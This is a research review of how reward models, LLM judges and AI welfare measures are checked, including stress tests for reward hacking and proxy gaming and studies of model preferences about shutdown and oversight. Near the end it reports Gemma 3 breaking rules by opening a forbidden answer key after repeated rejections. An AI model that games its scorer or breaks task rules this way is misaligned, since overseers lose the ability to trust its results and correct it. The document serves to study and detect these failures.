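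### When two scorers share a mistake

A proxy swap reveals an error only if the second scorer doesn't make the same one. Suppose two scorers each choose the better response in 80% of pairs. The table shows how the overlap between their mistakes affects the test.

| Overlap between the scorers' mistakes | How often they agree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 68% | 6% |
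| Half of each scorer's mistakes shared | 80% | 12.5% |
| All mistakes shared | 100% | 20% |

The pair of scorers that agrees most is the least useful as a check. High agreement between scorers is reassuring only when there is some reason to think they make different mistakes.

That reason is weaker when the two reward models share training data or pretraining. In an experiment discussed by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to measure the results. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because the two models had the same pretraining data, the gap may understate how much the policy exploited its reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a policy might be especially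 good at exploiting a reward model that shares its pretraining, but doesn't test this.

Choosing a less closely related scorer helps. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model, but it was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so they added a judge based on PaLM 2, another Google model, which wasn't trained on those data. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. If each judge correctly passes 90% of the criteria that a good response meets, and their mistakes are independent, the panel passes only 73%. Its score may therefore be lower than the training judge's even before any reward hacking, so the change in the gap during training matters more than the gap itself.

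Models from different companies can share mistakes, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4 Turbo with an open reward model suggests. Human labels are the best check on these mistakes, as long as people judge some responses on which the scorers agree, since scorers that make the same mistake won't disagree about it.

The sample should come from the optimised policy, where exploited errors are most common. If 1% of its responses contain a particular shared error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. People are inconsistent too, so several should judge each response, without seeing the scorers' verdicts. The *QUBRIC* annotators checked verdicts on which the judges agreed, but they could see the judges' labels and reasoning, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced them.

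## Stress tests that edit inputs or search for failures

Unlike a swap test, which changes the scorer and keeps the responses, a stress test usually keeps the scorer and changes the prompts or responses. Testers can choose edits whose correct effect on the score they know in advance. For example, rewording an answer without changing its meaning should leave its score about the same, while reversing its main claim should lower the score.

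A scorer needs to ignore changes of wording and react to changes of meaning. A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 passes the first check but fails the second, because it misses false statements. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source tool for testing LLM judges, therefore generates both kinds of edit. *RubricRobustness* uses only edits that make an answer worse. It takes answers that an automatic grader has already scored, then reverses statements, removes parts or adds off-topic text.

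Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* by altering reward-model inputs in ways that preserve the correct ranking. Even small alterations made leading reward models much less accurate, and some did worse than chance. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust to other kinds of edit too.

### Adding one feature at a time

An edit can change more than the tester intended. If a language model rewrites an answer to add jargon, it may also tidy the grammar, and either change could raise the score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) reduced this problem by rewriting each answer twice, once to add a feature and again to remove it. They then compared the two rewrites, since any general effect of rewriting should affect both.

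They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature and asking three people to compare each pair of answers. They calculated how often a scorer preferred the version with more of the feature (its skew) and how often it disagreed with the majority of the three people (its miscalibration). Skew alone can hide disagreement. If people prefer the version with more jargon in 50 of 100 pairs and the scorer prefers it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

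Four open reward models and three commercial LLM judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. The reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon. The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With only 100 pairs per feature, the standard error of a human preference rate is about 5 percentage points, so small differences may be noise, but these gaps are large.

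The reward models' training data may explain part of the problem, because a model can turn a mild tendency in annotators' choices into a general rule. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on extra pairs that marked the version with the unwanted feature as worse. After this training, the models chose the unwanted features at rates closer to people's, and the average gap in skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. But miscalibration fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, so the models still often disagreed with people about which answer was better. RewardBench scores stayed similar.

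### The Evaluator Stress Test

Edits can also help developers check a policy during training. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tests whether a policy's high scores come from good content or from formatting that the judge rewards. Its Evaluator Stress Test makes five format edits to an output, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping the length within 5% of the original. It also makes five content edits, which paraphrase the text or extract its key information but keep the layout.

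If J(y) is the judge's score for output y, the test calculates

Δ_format = J(y) − average score after the format edits

Δ_content = J(y) − average score after the content edits

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It flags the output if G is above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6 using separate human-labelled examples.

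In one example, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10, and people gave it 7.9. Format edits lowered the judge's score by 0.08 and content edits lowered it by 0.15, so G was 0.35 and the test didn't flag the summary. The judge gave a repetitive answer full of bullet points 8.2, but people gave it only 5.1. Format edits lowered the judge's score by 0.31 and content edits raised it by 0.12, so G was 1.63 and the test flagged the answer.

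Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither sensitivity is negative. If the format sensitivity in the second example had been 0.10, G would have been −5, and the rule as written would have missed the answer.

An audit checks that the edits preserve meaning. One language model must rate the original and edited texts as at least 85% similar, and another must find that each implies the other. When people checked 100 edits of each type, they agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of cases. About 94% of format edits passed the automatic audit. When format edits failed, the false alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%, but a fallback procedure that included human checks lowered it to 4.2%.

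The content edits also have to pass this audit, so they are not supposed to damage the answer. A good judge's score should barely change after a faithful paraphrase, so low content sensitivity doesn't show that the judge ignores content. Inserting deliberate errors would test that more directly.

Akter and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents, changing details such as the physics or the sensor noise. If an agent's high score disappears after a slight change in the physics, the agent was probably exploiting a bug. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the cases the method flagged were really gaming the score (precision), and it flagged 81.7% of all gaming cases (recall). For language models, they report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on 1,200 labelled examples.

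In the language-model tests, about 17.1% of outputs gamed the judge. At that rate, 1,000 outputs would give roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the judge | 134 | 37 | 171 |
| Not gaming the judge | 47 | 782 | 829 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Precision depends heavily on how common gaming is. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs gamed the judge, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the method would catch 16 of them and raise 55 false alarms, for a precision of 22%.

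The reported language-model figures are probably slightly too high. The paper gives 74.2% and 78.6% as overall results, but it gives the same figures for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. The other seven results are lower, so the overall figures must be lower too. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full detector, which fits the eight results better.

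Besides the edits, the full detector tracks whether the judge's scores still correlate with human ratings and looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. On confident falsehoods, sycophancy and invented citations, the edits alone caught only 12 to 18% of cases, because these faults survive a change of format. Tracking the correlation caught 67 to 71%, but it requires human ratings. The combined alarms still seem useful, since they typically came three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) before people noticed a decline, and intervening in response raised the model's win rate with human raters from 52.1 to 60.4%.

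### Is the drop more than chance?

An edit will lower some scores and raise others, so testers need to decide when the overall pattern is a real weakness. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) bases this decision on the reward model's confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the preferred response. An edit that shrinks the score gap from 2 to 1 lowers confidence from 88% to 73% without changing pairwise accuracy.

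For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the edit from the confidence before it. They then calculate

effect size = average loss of confidence / standard deviation of the losses.

If the edit has no systematic effect, each loss could just as easily have been a gain of the same size. The test therefore repeatedly flips the sign of each loss at random and recalculates the result. If c of B random versions show a loss at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). With 999 random versions and none as strong, it is 0.001.

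The reward model fails only if the p-value is below a set level and the effect size is above a set margin. The margin matters because a large sample can make a trivial loss statistically significant. Suppose confidence falls by an average of 0.5 percentage points on 2,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. This drop is 4.5 standard errors from zero, so it's very unlikely to be chance, but the effect size is only 0.1. The model would pass a test with a margin of 0.2.

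Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of edit, including odd punctuation in prompts and changes of style in responses. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if no edit had an effect. They therefore use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

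This effect size isn't suited to rare, severe failures. If an edit lowers confidence by 90 points on 1% of pairs and leaves the rest unchanged, the effect size is 0.10. It would also be 0.10 if those pairs lost only 9 points, because the average loss and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Since optimisation selects for rare errors, testers should also look at the worst individual losses.

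### Who decides that an edit is neutral?

The Evaluator Stress Test treats turning paragraphs into bullet points as a neutral edit. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, reward models strongly preferred lists and disagreed with people on only about 15% of those comparisons, so people must usually have preferred lists too. A tester who expected equal scores would have penalized the models for agreeing with people. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that a model adding useful headings may really be improving.

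Whether an edit is neutral also depends on the task, since a layout that suits a recipe may not suit a letter of condolence. Checking that an edit preserves meaning isn't enough to show that it is neutral, because two texts can mean the same thing but differ in quality.

One solution is to ask people which version they prefer, without telling them which is the original, and to call the edit neutral if they split about evenly. By that standard, sycophancy would be neutral in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, since people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, but the researchers trained their models to score it lower. Many developers would agree with that choice, but it comes from a judgement about what a good answer is, not from the raters' choices. An even split can also hide two groups with opposite tastes.

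Mistakes about whether an edit is neutral do more harm when developers use the edits for training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Bu and colleagues (2025), who examined two methods of reducing reward models' preference for length. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Length was partly a sign of useful detail, so removing its influence also removed some information about quality.

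### Searching for responses that the model misranks

Planned edits can reveal only the weaknesses that testers think of. A search can find others, because it uses the reward model's own scores to look for mistakes. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes one such method, REFORM, which looks for good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high.

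Searching for failures is difficult because it requires judging whether a response is good or bad without relying on the score under test. Pathmanathan and Huang start with a language model trained to give preferred answers and steer its writing towards low scores. If the model still writes a good answer, the low score is a mistake. To find bad answers with high scores, they steer a model trained on flipped preferences towards high scores. They limit how far the steering can move the text from what each model would otherwise write, which helps keep it readable.

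The REFORM experiments used Mistral 7B and two public datasets about helpfulness and safety. REFORM found both bad responses that the reward model overrated and good responses that it underrated. Random edits, and rewrites based on features suspected of influencing the score, could find the overrated responses but were poor at finding the underrated ones.

To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5% of training pairs that it ranked most confidently, because earlier research suggested that such pairs strongly influence training. They searched for misranked variants of their responses, added these to the training data with the intended ranking, and trained a new model. On average, the new model was more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings in test responses, and its accuracy on unedited pairs stayed about the same. The search didn't use these four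 edits, so the improvement extended beyond the failures it found.

The weak point is the labels on the new pairs. The search labels variants of good answers as good, but steering towards a low score may make an answer worse. Keeping only the low-scoring variants increases the share of wrong labels. Suppose the search produces 1,000 variants of good answers and damages 50 of them. If the reward model gives unduly low scores to 10% of the undamaged variants and correctly low scores to 80% of the damaged ones, the search will report 135 failures. Of these, 40 (30%) are damaged answers that the reward model scored correctly, and training on them would teach it to prefer bad answers. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to check how often variants kept their intended quality, but trained on them without human review. They suggest that developers could collect human labels for the variants.

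### Why passing an audit is not enough

A developer might correct a reward model that favours long answers, then confirm on a fixed set of responses that score no longer depends on length. Selecting responses by score may still favour a particular length, because selection compares responses to the same prompt, while the check may compare responses to different prompts.

In this example, a reward model is indifferent to length within each prompt, but gives higher scores on the prompt that needs longer answers.

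| Prompt | Length in words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Simple question | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Complex question | 400 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Complex question | 500 | 5 | 0.5 |

Across all four responses, the score rises by an average of 0.009 points per word. Subtracting 0.009 points per word reduces the overall correlation between score and length to zero. But the two answers to each prompt were tied before the correction, and now the shorter one wins on both prompts. The correction has created a bias toward shorter answers, though anyone relying on the audit would conclude that it had removed a length bias.

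Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in real reward models. They tested a published correction that fits a curve relating score to length and subtracts it. They drew 64 responses per prompt from a small Llama model and used each of five reward models to pick the best. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, which contains general requests, and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. On AlpacaEval, the correction cut the average strength of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table shows the average correlation among responses to the same prompt, the one that matters for best-of-64 selection.

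| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |

The correction worked well only for the older model. On AlpacaEval, three of the four newer models ended with a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of shorter answers. On GSM8K, all four ended with a stronger bias, in favour of longer ones.

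The correction had little effect on the quality of the selected answers. On AlpacaEval, the corrected models' picks won between 48.2 and 51.2% of comparisons with the original models' picks, after an adjustment for length. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the AllenAI model's share of correct answers fell from 71.5 to 67.9%. So the results are better evidence that the audit was misleading than that the correction did serious harm.

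A second correction, which removes a length-related pattern from the reward model's hidden states, did better. It weakened the bias within prompts for all five models on AlpacaEval and improved the selected answers for four. But Lamparth and colleagues had fitted it on other prompts from the same source. When *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction of this kind to unfamiliar data from RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's correlation between score and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

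Even an audit that measures the true quality of every response can't show whether a correction will help. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simplified model, in which a score adds up length, another irrelevant feature such as a confident tone, and true quality. The three are unrelated in the audit data, and the correction removes length from the score. Training on the corrected score gives better answers than training on the original if the chatbot's longer answers tend to be worse, and worse answers if they tend to be better. If its shorter answers tend to sound more confident, the correction makes the chatbot sound more confident. The audit results are the same in every case because they contain no information about the chatbot. Auditing the chatbot's own responses avoids this problem, but is still unreliable if training leads to responses that the chatbot rarely gave before.

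The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty reduced the average response from 204 to 170 tokens and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80 to 84%. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the optimisation from length to confidence. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and they didn't directly test whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher. The experiment used one reward model, one policy and one training dataset, with four runs at each penalty strength.

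They recommend testing a corrected reward model by optimising against it from at least two starting policies, and measuring both true quality and features that the correction didn't target, such as confidence and sycophancy. They reviewed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it. *BiasReducer* (2026) follows part of this advice. Its researchers settled on their corrections in advance, then used them to pick the best of 16, 64 and 256 responses from two policies, on prompts they hadn't used to choose the corrections. Even a test that follows all the advice can rule out new biases only in the features that researchers measure.

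## Measures of welfare, human and AI

People can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, so researchers can check a reward model against those judgements. Nobody can directly observe another person's wellbeing, let alone an AI system's, if it has any. Researchers therefore have to compare a welfare score with something they can observe, such as people's rankings, survey answers, spending or behaviour.

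### Scoring how pleasant a situation is

Hendrycks and colleagues built their pleasantness score from about 23,000 pairs of everyday situations in the larger ETHICS dataset. Workers wrote situations and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. For instance, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a laundry pod. Other workers then reranked the situations, and the researchers discarded any that caused substantial disagreement.

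The researchers evaluated models trained on these rankings with an ordinary test and a hard one. For the hard test, they used adversarial filtration, an automatic procedure meant to reduce the number of pairs that models can get right from superficial cues. The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word meanings, ignoring word order | 67.9 | 42.6 |
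| BERT-base | 73.4 | 44.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 73.7 | 64.8 |

BERT-base did worse than guessing on the hard test, so the cues it had learned led to wrong answers more often than right ones. But removing easy pairs is bound to lower scores, so the drop doesn't show how accurate these models would be on new everyday situations. GPT-3 lost only 8.9 points, perhaps because it was given a few examples instead of being trained on the dataset, and so had less chance to learn the dataset's quirks. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

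Some individual scores were absurd. RoBERTa-large gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 and winning $101,101 a score of 11.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies 98% confidence that the smaller prize is more pleasant. The model also scored "My cup is half full" 1.9 points above "My cup is half empty", and it scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The last mistake may have the same source as reward models' lack of a zero point. Workers ranked situations within sets they had written themselves, so the labels contain little direct information about how situations from different sets compare.

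In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to video. They wanted an alternative to watch time, which recommendation systems often maximise even though people may keep watching videos that make them envious or angry. One of their two datasets has rankings of 26,670 videos by pleasantness. The other has 61,046 short silent clips, and about 13 people per clip reported which of 27 emotions they felt.

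The emotion dataset keeps disagreement that ETHICS would have excluded, but its accuracy measure ignores most of that disagreement. A prediction counts as correct if the model's top emotion is among the viewers' top three. For one clip, 79% of viewers felt amusement and 21% surprise, so a model that predicted surprise would be scored as correct. The researchers discourage using the data in deployed systems because the annotators may not represent a broad range of cultures. Momentary pleasantness also differs from wellbeing, since someone can enjoy 200 clips in a row and later regret spending the evening that way.

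### Predicting life satisfaction

Surveys come closer to wellbeing by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Oparina, Tkatchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, tried to predict the answers of over a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States from other facts about them. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictions explain, using people whose data was not used to fit the model.

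Ordinary linear regression on standard variables such as age, income, health and marital status explained 10 to 13% of the variation. Gradient boosting, the best machine learning method tested, explained 13 to 14%. Adding every other available variable except direct measures of wellbeing and mental health raised these figures to about 22 to 28% for linear regression and 24 to 32% for gradient boosting. More information about each person therefore helped much more than a better algorithm. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

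Results also depend on which question the survey asks. In the American data, the models explained 42 to 46% of the variation in the previous day's negative feelings, such as worry and sadness, but only 26 to 30% for positive feelings. Household income was among the best predictors of how Americans rated their lives, but not of how they had felt the day before. An agency that used one of these scores to guide its spending would also be choosing how much weight to give to income.

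To see what such values of R² mean in practice, suppose an agency wants to help the least satisfied fifth of the population and picks the fifth with the lowest predicted satisfaction. The table assumes that predicted and actual satisfaction follow a joint normal distribution, which is only roughly true.

| R² | Share of the bottom fifth that the agency finds |
|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 20% |
| 0.12 | 35% |
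| 0.30 | 46% |
| 0.50 | 57% |
| 0.80 | 74% |

Even with all the survey variables, the agency would miss more than half the people it was looking for. Predictions this accurate are still useful for studying what correlates with satisfaction across a population, where individual errors partly cancel out.

### Poverty scores

Many governments that give cash or food to poor households must decide which households qualify. Measuring how much a household consumes takes a long interview, so they measure it for a sample and fit a model that predicts it from things quicker to check, such as the roof, the number of rooms and whether the family owns a fridge. They then score every household with the model and help those below a cut-off. This method is called a proxy means test.

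The table also applies to poverty scores. If a score explains half the variation in consumption and a programme uses it to select a fifth of households, the programme misses 43% of the poorest fifth. The programme has as many places as there are households in that fifth, so 43% of its places go to better-off households.

These errors can grow after the programme starts. A score built when only richer families had mobile phones will overrate poor households once phones become cheap. Families may also respond to the score. Suppose the cut-off is a predicted consumption of $100 a month, and owning a fridge adds $15. A family that scores $105 can qualify by hiding its fridge or selling it, though selling it leaves the family worse off in its own view. If enough families do this, having no fridge stops being good evidence of poverty.

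The government can find out, though, because consumption exists independently of the score. It can interview a new random sample of families, measure their consumption in full and compare the results with the predictions. The families need to know that these interviews won't affect their benefits, or they will have the same reason to hide things. An AI welfare score has no equivalent of the consumption survey, so researchers have mostly checked one measure against another.

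### Do measures of AI wellbeing agree?

Whether AI systems have welfare is an open question. If several measures track the same underlying state, they should agree with each other, but agreement wouldn't show that the state is welfare.

Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety used several measures in the study described earlier. They asked language models which of two conversations had made them happier, and had them rate single conversations from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). They also examined the tone of the models' open-ended answers, and gave models a way to end a conversation to see when they would use it.

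Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between the ratings and the comparisons across 42 models, so each accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. The correlation was higher for more capable models. This may be because they have more coherent states, or because they are better at playing a consistent character. A model that has learned how a cheerful assistant would react to abuse or praise will give compatible answers in both formats. Williams says the evidence does not rule out such role-play as an explanation.

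The researchers also trained probes, simple models that read a language model's hidden states, to predict its choices between conversations. On twelve models, the probes predicted 82.9% of choices correctly, compared with 84.6% for utility scores fitted directly to the choices. The hidden states therefore contain information about the choices, but because the probes were trained on those choices, they can't provide an independent check on what the choices mean.

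Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts. The main dimension of variation among these patterns had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. However, the model used the same patterns for its own side of a conversation, for users and for characters in stories, so an active "fear" pattern can't be used to tell whose fear it represents.

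### Optimising one measure and watching the others

Ren's team also optimised inputs, which they call euphorics, to raise a model's wellbeing score. Some are texts about pleasant scenes, such as sunlight through leaves and children's laughter, while others are images or sequences of numbers fed directly into the model. Ren told Fortune (2026) that the optimisation used only the model's choices between A and B. But an image optimised this way also raised the model's ratings of its own happiness, changed the tone of its open-ended answers and made it less likely to end the conversation.

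Optimising euphorics on A-or-B choices and then checking them with other measures is the same design as optimising a policy against one reward model and checking it with held-out scorers. The other measures moved too. They needn't have if the euphorics had merely exploited a quirk of the A-or-B format, so the result counts against that explanation.

The size of each change matters as well as its direction. If an image raised the comparison score by 3 standard deviations, the linear forecast used earlier for reward models would give a rise of 1.4 in the happiness rating, so a rise of only 0.3 would fall well short of the forecast. All four measures also come from the same model, so an image that makes the model tend to write cheerful text could raise all four.

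The Center for AI Safety researchers also used the same method to train some images that lower the scores, as a further check on whether their measures tracked the same thing. They advise against scaling up such work, since it would deliberately cause suffering if the models can suffer.

### What models say and what they do

Psychologists often compare what people say they like with what they choose. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) did this with three Claude models. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, and used the answers to write 20 letters on its favourite topics. They put these letters in one room of a text-based virtual world. Three other rooms held letters with coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour of all four rooms, the model could move around and read freely.

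In some sessions, the researchers changed the prices after the model had read four letters. Entering the room with its favourite topics then cost 20 of its 200 coins, while entering the room with criticism cost 2. In other sessions, the model earned 20 coins for entering the room with criticism and 2 for entering the room with its favourite topics. A model with a stable preference should give up some coins to satisfy it, but there should be a limit to how many.

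Across 90 sessions, the models' stated preferences generally correlated with their behaviour, though more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a 42-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure autonomy, purpose in life and other parts of human wellbeing. They then repeated it with irrelevant changes, such as telling the model to add a flower emoji after every word or to dislike cats. These changes generally altered the answers, although not at random. Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether their methods measure welfare.

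### How much depends on the question format?

These studies differ in their models, outcomes and question formats, so when their results disagree, it is unclear which difference is responsible. For example, *Utility Engineering* found coherent preferences in language models, while Mikaelson and colleagues found them in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and topic they tested. To isolate the effect of format, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes in five formats, five times each. The outcomes included shutdown, free time, losing memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing conversation.

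Hung's five elicitation instruments were:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction by the model of what it would choose
- a series of offers of points, each with a cost whose intensity rises on a numbered scale, to see when the model gives up the points
- the same series with the intensity in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another.

He put the scores from each model and instrument on a common scale, then used generalisability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. Suppose one model's answers favour free time more strongly than other models' answers do. If this happens with every instrument, it adds to the model-by-outcome variance, V_MO. If it happens only in forced choices, it adds to the model-by-instrument-by-outcome variance, V_MIO. Hung's main result is the second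 as a share of the total:

V_MIO / (V_MIO + V_MO) = 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876.

So 87.6% of the variation that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's depended on the instrument.

Chance alone would produce a share above zero, because the instruments are imprecise. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which one fixed set of preferences determined each model's answers to all five instruments. The share averaged 0.278 in these simulations, was below 0.365 in 95% of them and never exceeded 0.442. In the real data, it stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when he left out any one instrument, any one model or a group of four outcomes that fit the verbal scale poorly.

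The generalisability coefficient, G, estimates how well the differences between models' preferences would hold up with a new set of instruments. With n instruments, k repeats and a variance between repeats of V_R = 0.3279, it is

G = V_MO / (V_MO + V_MIO/n + V_R/(nk)).

For Hung's five instruments and five repeats, G is 0.348. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. The last column of the table gives the formula's result when k is unlimited.

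| Instruments | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Asking the same question more often barely helps, because repetition reduces only the last term.

### What the 87.6% covers

Hung describes G as the reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes, but the formula leaves out the preferences that all the models share and counts only what distinguishes that model from the others. The overlap was large, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 between the rankings of the five models in the main analysis.

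Someone who wants to know what a single model prefers should count the shared part as well. This adds Hung's variance for outcomes, 0.1883, to V_MO in the numerator and denominator, and adds the variance that instruments cause in all models alike, 0.3124, to V_MIO. With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient rises from 0.35 to 0.65, and reaching 0.80 takes about 11 instruments instead of 38. One instrument used once still gives only 0.21. Anthropic has promised to question its models before retiring them and to publish the answers. Using several formats would make that record much more reliable, but the shared part of the answers would show little about how one model differs from others.

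G also varied by outcome. It was 0.89 for human oversight, 0.77 for receiving criticism and 0.75 for the properties of a successor model, but zero for deletion of the model's weights, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing conversation. The models may all have the same preference about these last four outcomes, or the instruments may be too crude to find a difference among five models, so a zero doesn't show that models are indifferent.

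Hung's method requires a score in every cell of the design, so he had to exclude Hermes, Claude and Llama, which left five models. Hermes often ran into the length limit or gave answers that he couldn't score. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score, which left no ranking to analyse. Tagliabue and Dung's best evidence comes from Claude models, which Hung excluded, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Hung kept Gemini even though 96% of its exchange-rate answers were also zero. Rescaling such answers turns a few nonzero ones into a whole ranking, which probably inflates the effect of the instrument, but the main result held after removing either Gemini or the exchange-rate questions.

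The five instruments also provide fewer than five independent measures. Forced choices and predictions of them ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two series of offers correlated at 0.86. Forced choices correlated with the offers at 0.01 for the numbered scale and −0.29 for the verbal one. With 15 outcomes, −0.29 could easily be chance, and Hung can't completely rule out that he scored the verbal scale in the wrong direction. Ren's team found better agreement between formats, but their conversations ranged from creative work to abuse, and such large contrasts are easier to detect than a preference between two kinds of retirement.

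Hung, an independent researcher, did this work alone during a research sprint in August 2026 and collected all the answers through one service in 102 minutes. He recorded his hypotheses and analysis rules beforehand, but not with a third party. He also planned a behavioural measure but didn't have time to build it, so his results don't show whether choices with consequences would agree with the answers in any of the five formats.

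### Can anything outside the score test it?

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the more basic objection that developers shape both an AI system and the signs of its welfare, so ordinary training decisions can create or suppress the evidence. For example, most of the models Tagliabue and Dung considered for their questionnaire refused to take part up to 80 to 100% of the time, because their training discourages talk of feelings. Denials from a model trained this way aren't evidence that it has no feelings, nor would claims of suffering be evidence if a model were trained to make them.

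Hermes and Llama started from the same base model and differ only in their later training, but in Hung's data their rankings of the 15 outcomes had a correlation of just 0.05. Later training may have given them different preferences, but the evidence is weak because Hermes gave so few usable answers that noise could explain the result.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that no outside test can expose a bad welfare measure. If a developer overestimates a model's ability to write software, the software will eventually fail, but overestimating the model's welfare need not cause any visible failure. The ICML version of *Position* concludes that welfare in AI systems is a choice about design and evaluation, not a property that researchers can discover.

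Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reply with a narrower claim. By "functional welfare" they mean welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's internal estimate of how well it is doing at its goals. They make no claim about feelings or moral status, so the idea is justified if it helps to predict behaviour. They proposed three tests and tried them on Google's Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly telling it that its answers were wrong.

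Jhaveri and colleagues used a convergence test to check whether different measures move together. After Gemma's answers to ordinary requests had been rejected four times, another model rated Gemma's frustration at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations without rejection. Gemma's own reports and probes of its hidden states also moved towards distress, but the measures peaked in different situations. On impossible puzzles, for example, the rated frustration was high but the frustration probe didn't move significantly. Jhaveri and colleagues count this as a partial pass.

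To test prediction, researchers gave Gemma chances to break rules in new situations. It did so 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all the difference came from opening a forbidden answer key. The frustration and desperation probes helped to predict rule-breaking, even after allowing for the number of rejections, but directly strengthening the desperation pattern didn't increase rule-breaking, so this was another partial pass. A model can also infer from rejection that its methods aren't working, so Gemma may have opened the answer key because it had run out of other options, whether or not it was in anything like a state of frustration.

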